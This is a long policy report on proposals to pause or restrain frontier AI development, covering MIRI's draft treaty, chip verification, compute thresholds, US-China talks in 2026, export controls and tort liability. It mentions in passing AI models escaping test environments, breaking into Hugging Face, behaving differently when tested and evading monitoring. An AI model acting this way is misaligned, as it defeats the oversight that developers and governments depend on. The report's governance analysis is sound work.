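| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | A ban |

These limits are very low. The ban starts at a tenth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and would have outlawed training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took slightly more. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure to allow for algorithmic progress and because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already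 had, and the signatories scrapped dozens of large warships to meet them.

The lower limit on post-training may matter more now. The draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Companies therefore couldn't keep improving models of a fixed size with large-scale reinforcement learning, which Kaplan credits with much of the recent gain in capability. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

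The draft would also require anyone whose chips have more combined computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s to put them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. To stop people avoiding the rule by splitting a large cluster into small ones, the draft treats chips as a single cluster if they share a site, have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or are used together on the same job.

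The draft also restricts research, which is its most intrusive part. Algorithmic progress would steadily weaken a fixed limit on compute, so governments would control or forbid work on general-purpose training methods that greatly raise capability or save compute. They would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on ways of training a model across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they make a strong case that a long halt requires it, because capability comes from both compute and methods. A halt of a year or two could probably work without these restrictions, and scientists would accept it far more readily.

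An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement and decide by consensus. It would oversee a technical body whose director could tighten the thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency. A country that had doubts about another could demand an explanation within five days and request a short-notice inspection. If the council confirmed a violation, it could call for sanctions or require the offender to give up hardware. As a last resort, the draft allows members to launch a cyber or military attack on a facility that is developing superintelligence.

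If the council has to approve inspections by consensus, however, either of the two powers could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities or a finding that it had cheated. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and on the inspectors already in the other's data centres. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister draft published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by letting a simple majority of the council order an inspection. It has the same training limits, but its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the Security Council. Majority voting is better for catching cheats, but Washington and Beijing would surely be less willing to accept it.

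Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil made an earlier, simpler proposal in 2023. Its main provision is a worldwide cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a model, and it leaves the signatories to negotiate an enforcement agency afterwards. It also calls for emergency plans and whistleblower protection. A short treaty would be quicker to agree, but MIRI's draft shows how much the signatories would still have to settle, including who counts the chips and what happens to a member that refuses an inspection.

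Some recent proposals would let development continue under shared supervision. Amodei made one to the Security Council in September 2026, which dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) summarises. Countries would start with narrow agreements that everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and would build common standards for testing whether models can escape control or help people misuse them. This requires much less of governments than a halt does. It also depends on tests that can identify a dangerous model before it does damage, and Scher and colleagues think no such tests are reliable enough. MIRI's preference for a ban over Amodei's standards stems more from this disagreement about testing than from any difference over diplomacy.

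### How inspectors would check

Verification starts with finding the chips. New ones are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip and where it goes. Chips already in use are harder to track. Governments would require owners to declare them and check the declarations against sales records, electricity use, satellite images and intelligence. The sister draft gives countries 120 days to locate their clusters and move them into declared facilities, which looks far too optimistic given the number of data centres now in use.

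Scher and colleagues argue that the old chips will still matter after new ones outnumber them, because cheating takes a certain number of hidden chips, whatever their share of the world's total. They are right, but hidden chips become less useful as they age and break, so the problem should shrink if inspectors keep control of new production.

Inspectors would then have to establish whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Large-scale training usually involves thousands of chips exchanging data very quickly, so one method is to limit the speed of the connections between them. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because a model in training spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers. For now, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the facility, which would have to shut if they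 couldn't verify what its chips were doing.

Checks on research would depend more on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the code of permitted training runs, which would suggest forbidden research. Whistleblowers are a real threat to a secret project in a country with a free press, but presumably less so in China, where American negotiators would most want to rely on them.

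Much of this exists in some form. The chip supply chain is concentrated, intelligence agencies watch large building projects, and inspectors have decades of practice with nuclear and chemical weapons. But there is no international AI agency to employ inspectors and no shared register of chips. The technology for checking chips remotely is at an early stage, and Scher and colleagues expect that owners could get round it, for instance by refusing to update a chip's software. An agreement signed now would therefore depend on inspectors working inside data centres. That is workable for a few hundred large sites, but both governments would dislike it because it exposes commercial and military secrets.

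A bigger problem is that the draft is becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues designed it to stop development before AI could do much AI research. Once AI can do that, they write, governments have to control how people use models as well as what they train, which takes more invasive measures. METR's finding that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that this point is close or has already passed. If so, people could use today's best models to develop better training methods throughout the pause unless that use were restricted. Negotiators would need to add limits on using AI for AI research, and those limits would be harder to verify than a cap on training.

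### Outsiders, secret projects and the way out

Countries outside an agreement could continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years, so even an agreement between those two would gain useful time. They expect most other countries to join, either to keep access to chips or under pressure of sanctions. Taiwan would be a difficult case because it makes most of the chips but China does not recognise it as a state. The same problem arose with nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

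The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partly encouraging precedent. It has nearly universal membership, and far fewer countries have the bomb than once seemed likely. But India, Pakistan and Israel built it without joining, and North Korea joined and later left. The world has survived these four exceptions, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it could not survive even one country building it, so the draft permits military action. The threat might work against a small country with one large data centre, but it is hardly believable against a country with nuclear weapons. If that country's government did believe the threat, it might start a war over a mistaken report.

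Secret projects inside member countries are the other obvious danger. Scher and colleagues think large hidden state facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments will have more reason to build them as AI becomes more powerful. This is a reason to reach an agreement early. A military data centre that already existed when inspectors arrived would be harder to detect than one under construction, and every year of delay adds chips that somebody could hide. The formula for cheating suggests that verification needn't be perfect. An 80% chance of detection would deter a state that stood to lose a lot, but would do little to deter one that thought superintelligence would make it unbeatable.

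Critics also worry that the draft doesn't settle how the pause would end. It only lists possible conditions, such as years of success in alignment research and a carefully run international project to continue development. Because the council works by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely. A member may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but in that time the others may act to ensure that it cannot build superintelligence. Few governments would agree to give up both their AI industry and a practical way to leave. A renewable term of, say, three years would be easier to accept, but everyone would spend the last year preparing to resume development as fast as possible.

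Scher and colleagues concede that a halt of five years might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer a longer one because alignment may be very hard, and because a halt would also give leaders time to deal with mass unemployment and misuse. A government that is unsure how long it will need might do best to begin with a five-year halt, since it can extend a pause that works, while demanding one that lasts decades may result in no pause at all.

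An agency that monitors the world's computing power could abuse its authority. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. But people who think it is decades away, or impossible, would be accepting a definite increase in state power to prevent a speculative concentration of private power. The two-member council would add to their worry by giving the United States and China a veto over everyone else's research. The 15-seat version would spread power more widely.

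The most common objection is that governments do not want to do any of this. MIRI agrees, but replies that political will is often missing until an accident or a public outcry produces it. It suggests approaching the agreement in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. After that, they would limit training and jointly test verification. This sequence makes sense because the first steps are useful even if the later ones never happen, though a government could also use those first steps to look responsible while still racing to develop AI.

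### Stopping only if others stop

A conditional pause is a promise to stop if, and only if, named others credibly stop too. LawAI, for example, describes a law under which an American pause would begin when China adopted its own. A state can make such a promise first without falling behind, because it doesn't have to stop if its rivals carry on. Two such promises may be enough in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma each state would still be tempted to cheat once the other had stopped, so the promises have to come with inspections.

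A pause that depends on China credibly pausing too must define "credibly". China could pass a law to meet a weak condition and then ignore it, while a condition requiring proof that every Chinese data centre has complied may never be met. The agreement should specify the evidence in advance, for example that inspectors have counted the chips at declared sites and found no training above the threshold for 90 days. It should also depend on as few countries as possible. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect because it requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list.

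The same condition can end the pause. If one side breaks the limit, the other is free to resume, which gives the agreement a penalty that needs no court. Ending the pause automatically would be dangerous, because inspectors make mistakes. If the chance of a false accusation is 5% a year and the first accusation ends the pause, the pause has a 60% chance of lasting ten years even if everybody complies. The five-day inquiry in MIRI's draft is meant to deal with such cases, but five days seems very short for settling whether a superpower has hidden a data centre.

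Conditional promises are also a fair test of companies and governments that say only competition stops them from slowing down. If they mean it, they should be willing to say publicly what they would do if their rivals stopped. This is the question thezvi wants Amodei to answer. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic "will slow down as much as necessary" to make its releases safe. That promise leaves Anthropic to decide what is necessary, although it sounds stronger than a conditional pause.

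### Where diplomacy stands

The Security Council first discussed the risks of AI in 2023, when China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. On 23 September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Council alongside Bengio, who told it that the dangers were "real and imminent". Altman called for cooperation between governments. Delangue was more worried that a few companies and countries might control powerful AI than about the technology itself, and said that fear was a poor basis for decisions. None of the three executives is reported to have asked for a halt.

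The United States left little room for an agreed pause. Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international bodies should share good practice and not set up a global regulatory scheme, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and better regulation. China also wants the UN to have a central role, so the two countries disagree about the forum as well as the rules. Because the United States can veto any Security Council resolution, direct talks with China are the more promising route.

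Those talks have moved faster than Trump's speeches suggest. In September the US and China added a dialogue on AI to their regular trade consultations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

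An incident channel could still be very valuable. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company by itself, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. The channel also resembles the second stage of MIRI's plan. However, it does not limit what either country may train, and neither country has publicly committed to warning the other of a large training run, which would be a more useful step towards a pause.

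Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, set out larger ambitions for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested they might discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep cyber and biological weapons from non-state groups. Shared testing methods would be equally useful whether or not the two countries intended to pause AI development. They would help any later agreement, because countries can't set a limit on dangerous capabilities until they measure them in the same way.

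Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate and keep AI under human control, while Trump spoke against global rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism. The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump had refused to slow AI development eight weeks earlier, so the announcement is a noticeable change of tone, though not yet a policy.

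The most concrete result of the Shenzhen talks was an agreement between the two presidents, reported by Bessent, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even if both sides comply fully, it restricts only how armies use AI and does not limit what companies build.

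Meanwhile, competition over hardware has intensified. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Such controls are compatible with a pause, and MIRI's draft would use them against countries that refuse to join. But using them against China, the main partner in a future agreement, gives it more reason to build its own chip industry, which would put more of the world's chips beyond the reach of outside inspectors.

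Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the group's presidency. Andy Burnham hopes to use the presidency to bring rich countries together around common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to Politico, as retold in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, few people know what form his pact would take, and he is likely to avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin with private talks. If the forecasts of fully automated AI research in 2027 are right, the Manchester summit may come too late to agree a pause before AI research is automated.

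## Limits on computing power

Most proposals for a pause set a limit for developers in floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of computation. Computing power is easier to police than anything else that goes into a model. People can copy data and methods in seconds, but chips are physical objects that governments can count, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide because it uses about as much electricity as a small city.

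A regulator can also restrict compute before a model exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute to safety tests as the trigger for a pause, because testers can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Not relying on tests is an advantage now that models have broken out of their test environments. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and limiting it helps only while dangerous models need a lot of it.

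### Caps, thresholds, export controls and tracking

A training cap bans training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's later draft starts its ban at the same level. A reporting threshold allows runs above a set amount but requires the developer to take steps such as publishing a safety plan or testing the model. Export controls restrict which foreigners may buy chips. Tracking shows governments where the chips have gone, and limits built into the hardware could stop a chip from working for an owner who breaks the rules.

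| | US federal government | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | None. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause training above 10^25 | None | None |
| Threshold for reporting or testing | None since January 2025 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Export controls on chips | In force against China since 2022, and tighter since November 2026 | None, since this is a federal matter | No general ban on selling AI chips to China, though the Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's advanced machines |
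| Tracking or limits in chips | Proposals in Congress | None | None |

California's SB 53 took effect in 2026 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and include more in their reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same computing threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

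Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper recommends starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But even a transparency law must specify whom it covers, and a threshold set in FLOP is the kind of detail that goes out of date.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European threshold is less rigid than the American ones because developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it that is as capable as models above it.

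President Biden's 2023 executive order set a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act, which has not become law, would set minimum federal rules and treat recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

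Tracking can start with a register of chips and their buyers, but buyers can resell chips or smuggle them. A location check is harder to evade. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can sign, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, proposed location checks for exported AI chips.

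Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further and build the limits into the chips. A chip might stop working unless it received a new licence code every few weeks, or it might connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips, which would keep clusters small. They concede that some of these mechanisms are not ready to use. Chips already in data centres would also lack them, so for some years this approach could only supplement inspections.

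### From chips to FLOP

An H100 chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second. In training it is idle much of the time because data doesn't reach it fast enough, so a reasonable figure is 4 × 10^14. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips gives the cluster's speed, and dividing a compute threshold by that speed gives the number of seconds the cluster needs to reach it.

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
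|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

This explains why MIRI's draft lets people keep 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. An owner with that many would take five years to reach the amount of computation the draft bans. Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. Only companies with tens of thousands of chips can reach 10^26 FLOP within a few months, so a government could monitor all of them. Anyone with 1,000 chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, and far more owners have that many.

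Developers could also spread a training run over many sites. This used to be impractical because connections between cities are much slower than those inside a data centre. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is tiny by frontier standards.

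Splitting a training run across several sites doesn't change its total FLOP, so a law like California's would still apply, but it does make cheating harder to detect. If they lost no efficiency by working apart, twenty hidden sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The chips would have cost about $10 million in 2025. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 2,000 such sites. A secret network is therefore a serious problem for a worldwide ban at 10^24 FLOP but hardly one for a law that applies at 10^26.

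### When dangerous models need less compute

Algorithmic progress is the bigger threat to all these limits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it cuts the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would then take 10^24, which 1,000 H100s could perform in a month.

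The rate is uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it. If methods improved only threefold a year, the same fall would take 4.2 years. If AI made research progress twice as fast, it would take 1.3 years.

Small developers may also benefit less than this arithmetic suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one technique makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. If much recent progress is like this, measurements at the frontier overstate how soon a small hidden cluster could train a dangerous model. A cap would then stay effective for longer, though not indefinitely.

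The compute thresholds in American state law may already be too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below them, including some that advanced the frontier. Under the California and New York definitions, a model below 10^26 FLOP isn't a frontier model, however capable it is, so Anthropic would have no duty under them to publish a report when it released such a model. The EU's lower threshold should cover more of these models, but perhaps not all, since many used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Kaplan.

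The news also worried people who want an international agreement. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for plans that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train something dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more. Nesov roughly estimates that Claude Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26, and that a developer with this year's better methods would still need 10^26 to match it. If that is right, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer in California and the most powerful models are still above the threshold. But sixfold progress a year would remove that threefold margin in little more than seven months.

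Compute can also mislead when comparing models of about the same age. GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by Transformer. OpenAI had found better ways to use its compute.

### Keeping the limits useful

Governments can lower a threshold as methods improve. If methods improve sixfold each year, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can change its threshold without the full approval of Parliament. California's officials must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but legislators have to pass them. Miotti's treaty provides for an annual review, but a threshold could be six times too high by the time it is reviewed.

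Officials would also need a way to choose the new threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a broad set of tasks and lowering the threshold whenever one matches earlier performance with less compute. If a new model equalled last year's best with a sixth of the compute, the threshold would fall to a sixth of its previous level. This is sensible, but each reduction extends the rules to more developers. A company with 1,000 H100s could reach 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in under three months. Requiring such a company to file a report is a modest burden, much smaller than forbidding it to train the model.

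An alternative to limiting computing power is to regulate what models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a compromise between the two in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies would base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods.

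A limit on loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan's figures, reproduced by ITHome, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on a capability index where o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that limiting pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety risks of its own. Kaplan favours testing both what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI contributes to building its successors.

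Those tests are closer to what people fear, but they come late, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The two approaches work better together. A regulator can calculate compute in advance and use it to decide which developers must submit to testing, then use the test results to decide what they may do next. The threshold can then be fairly low, because crossing it leads to testing rather than a ban.

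### Compute outside the training run

Training thresholds don't cover most of what companies do with their chips. A company that runs a finished model on 100,000 H100s for a month performs another 10^26 operations, none of which count toward the threshold. Yet a model often does better when it works on a problem for longer, and a company can set thousands of copies to work on AI research. A law could cap the size of every training run and still allow companies to develop more powerful AI in these ways.

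Chips still matter despite algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and companies need chips to serve their customers. Transformer cites one estimate that serving customers took up 44% of OpenAI's compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even if individual models use less of it than outsiders thought. Limits on a company's chips, or on how it divides them among uses, can therefore keep working after limits on single training runs have failed.

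Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% for serving customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by about a year.

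A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting the researchers' share of the company's compute from 64% to 15% leaves them with less than a quarter of what they had. If the company's total compute grows fivefold a year, they return to their old level in about eleven months. The cap therefore provides only a delay, and Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over unless governments used it to agree on something more durable.

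California may try something similar. On 18 November its government recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The cap would limit the computing power a company uses to have AIs do AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Wiblin thinks companies couldn't escape the cap by moving all their researchers out of the state within months, and considers a court challenge a bigger risk than Congress overriding the law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

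The main difficulty would be deciding what counts as research. Engineers who use a model to fix a customer's software may learn something that improves the next model, and a company could describe much of its research as product work. Auditors would need to see code and internal records as well as electricity bills. Auditing a handful of Californian companies this way would still be easier than auditing foreign data centres.

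### Export controls and the race with China

Export controls restrain only the country that can't buy the chips. If NVIDIA is barred from selling a chip to a data centre in Shenzhen, it can sell that chip to one in Texas, so the controls don't slow American developers and may leave them with more chips. A quota on chip production would restrain everyone, as would a tax on chips or a cap on training if other countries adopted it too.

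The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In December 2025, Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The November 2026 rules tightened the restrictions. These changes make it hard to judge what a steady policy would have achieved.

China is still short of chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that it is six to seven months behind the United States, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models and methods to follow. The article concludes that limiting American companies' compute would erase a sizeable part of their lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up half its chips loses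 much less than half its progress. China's shortage makes it more plausible that American companies would keep some of their lead, since Chinese companies could not easily buy the chips they would need to exploit an American slowdown.

The best argument that export controls help to restrain AI is that a longer lead gives the United States more time to slow down. Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible for that reason. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that the United States would ever use the time. People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would make the country more comfortable about slowing down, but when Qian asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is partly psychological, because people who fear losing to China find new signs that it is catching up, whatever the benchmarks show.

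Supporters of the controls could answer this objection by specifying how large a lead would require American companies to slow down. A law might, for example, require a slowdown whenever independent testers estimate that the lead exceeds nine months. Without such a commitment, the controls are only a way to win the race, and China has every reason to see them that way.

The United States could also use its export controls as leverage. China wants advanced chips, so the United States could offer to sell them for use in monitored data centres if China accepted a verified limit on training. This would give China a reason to comply and put more of its chips where inspectors could count them. But the offer becomes less valuable to China as its own chip industry improves, and the United States would have to be willing to give up part of its hardware advantage.

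## How tort liability could restrain developers

Tort liability restrains a developer through the damages it expects to pay for any injuries its model might cause. Officials therefore do not have to decide in advance how much training is too much, as they would under a compute limit.

A company that doesn't have to pay for the harm it causes can profit from a gamble that is terrible for everyone else. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan interviewed Weil, a law professor who wants to use tort law against catastrophic risks from AI. Weil's example was a company with an even chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The gamble has an expected value of $50 billion to the company. But if each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the risk has an expected cost to the world of $80 billion.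 Damages are a way of making the company bear this cost, which economists call an externality because it falls on outsiders.

A company that expects to pay for any accident it causes will test for longer or delay the release, which may prevent both the accident and the lawsuit. For this to work, victims must be able to trace their injury to a particular company. Victims of climate change can't, because every car and power station contributes to it, so Weil prefers a carbon tax for that problem. When an AI system injures somebody, one identifiable company is more likely to have built it.

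### What the victim must prove in a negligence case

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and so caused damage of a kind that courts compensate. Each of these elements is hard to apply to AI.

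Duty is the easiest element of negligence to establish, because everyone, including AI companies, must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. But the duty covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot talks to a child in a sexual way, ordinary negligence law may offer no remedy. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to cover model behavior that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. That extension seems sensible and fairly small.

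Breach is usually the biggest obstacle, because courts ask a narrow question. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that when someone driving a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was necessary or a smaller car would have done. A court would likewise ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have built the model at all. The victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody knows of one for the failures that worry researchers most.

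Industry standards make negligence a little easier to prove. If a company skips a test that all its rivals run, the victim can use that as good evidence of carelessness, so even voluntary standards have some legal force. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that American courts consider what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common, so they can find a whole industry negligent. A jury would still need expert testimony that every leading company had been careless. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that many of the people qualified to give it have close ties to those companies.

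Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks it is premature to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are so new. Weil (2025) disputes this in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier's worry has some force in negligence cases, because juries use those norms to judge what is reasonable. It has less force when the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

In the most blatant cases, Ramakrishnan would let juries infer negligence from what the model did. If a chatbot urges a teenager to commit suicide, the family could take its case to a jury without finding out which test the company had skipped. Courts already allow a similar inference for the kinds of accident that rarely happen without negligence. This would save victims a lot of money and time, but it would do less for someone a model had injured in an unprecedented way.

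The victim must then show that the breach caused the injury. Someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI model. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third sold it, the victim may have to work out which of them was at fault. Most states reduce this burden by allowing victims to collect the full amount from any of the responsible companies, which can then sue each other for their shares.

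Courts also reject claims for injuries that a defendant could not have foreseen. If a driver carelessly cuts off another car and that car is hit at a junction two miles later, the first driver isn't liable for the collision, even though it would not have happened without the delay. AI companies have warned so often about dangerous models that they could hardly call the general danger unforeseeable. But the exact way a model goes wrong will usually surprise them, so the result depends on how broadly the judge describes the harm. Judges have similar freedom when criminals misuse a product. Some have allowed claims against companies that failed to guard their products against foreseeable misuse, while others have shielded gun makers from claims over shootings.

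Finally, a plaintiff must show damage that the law recognises. Nobody can sue because AI-generated lies changed an election, for example. When someone is killed, almost every American state lets relatives recover for what they lost and the estate recover for what the victim suffered before dying, but nobody can recover the value of the victim's life to the victim. Weil told Filan that, on a strict reading, a quick and painless extinction of humanity would therefore result in no damages. He doubts that any court would be so literal, but the same rule also lowers awards after ordinary deaths.

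### Product liability and strict liability

Product liability would rarely avoid these problems. Lawyers often describe it as strict, meaning that the victim need not prove carelessness, and that is true of manufacturing defects, where one item leaves the factory different from the rest. But copies of a model are normally identical, so the victim would nearly always have to challenge its design and show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. That is about as hard as naming a reasonable precaution. Victims can also sue over missing warnings, though a warning would not make a dangerous model safe. Courts haven't settled whether software is a product, and product liability doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

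Courts apply a more genuine form of strict liability to activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil thinks creating powerful systems nobody understands belongs in the same category. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should* lists the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, among those that have also called for strict liability for general-purpose AI.

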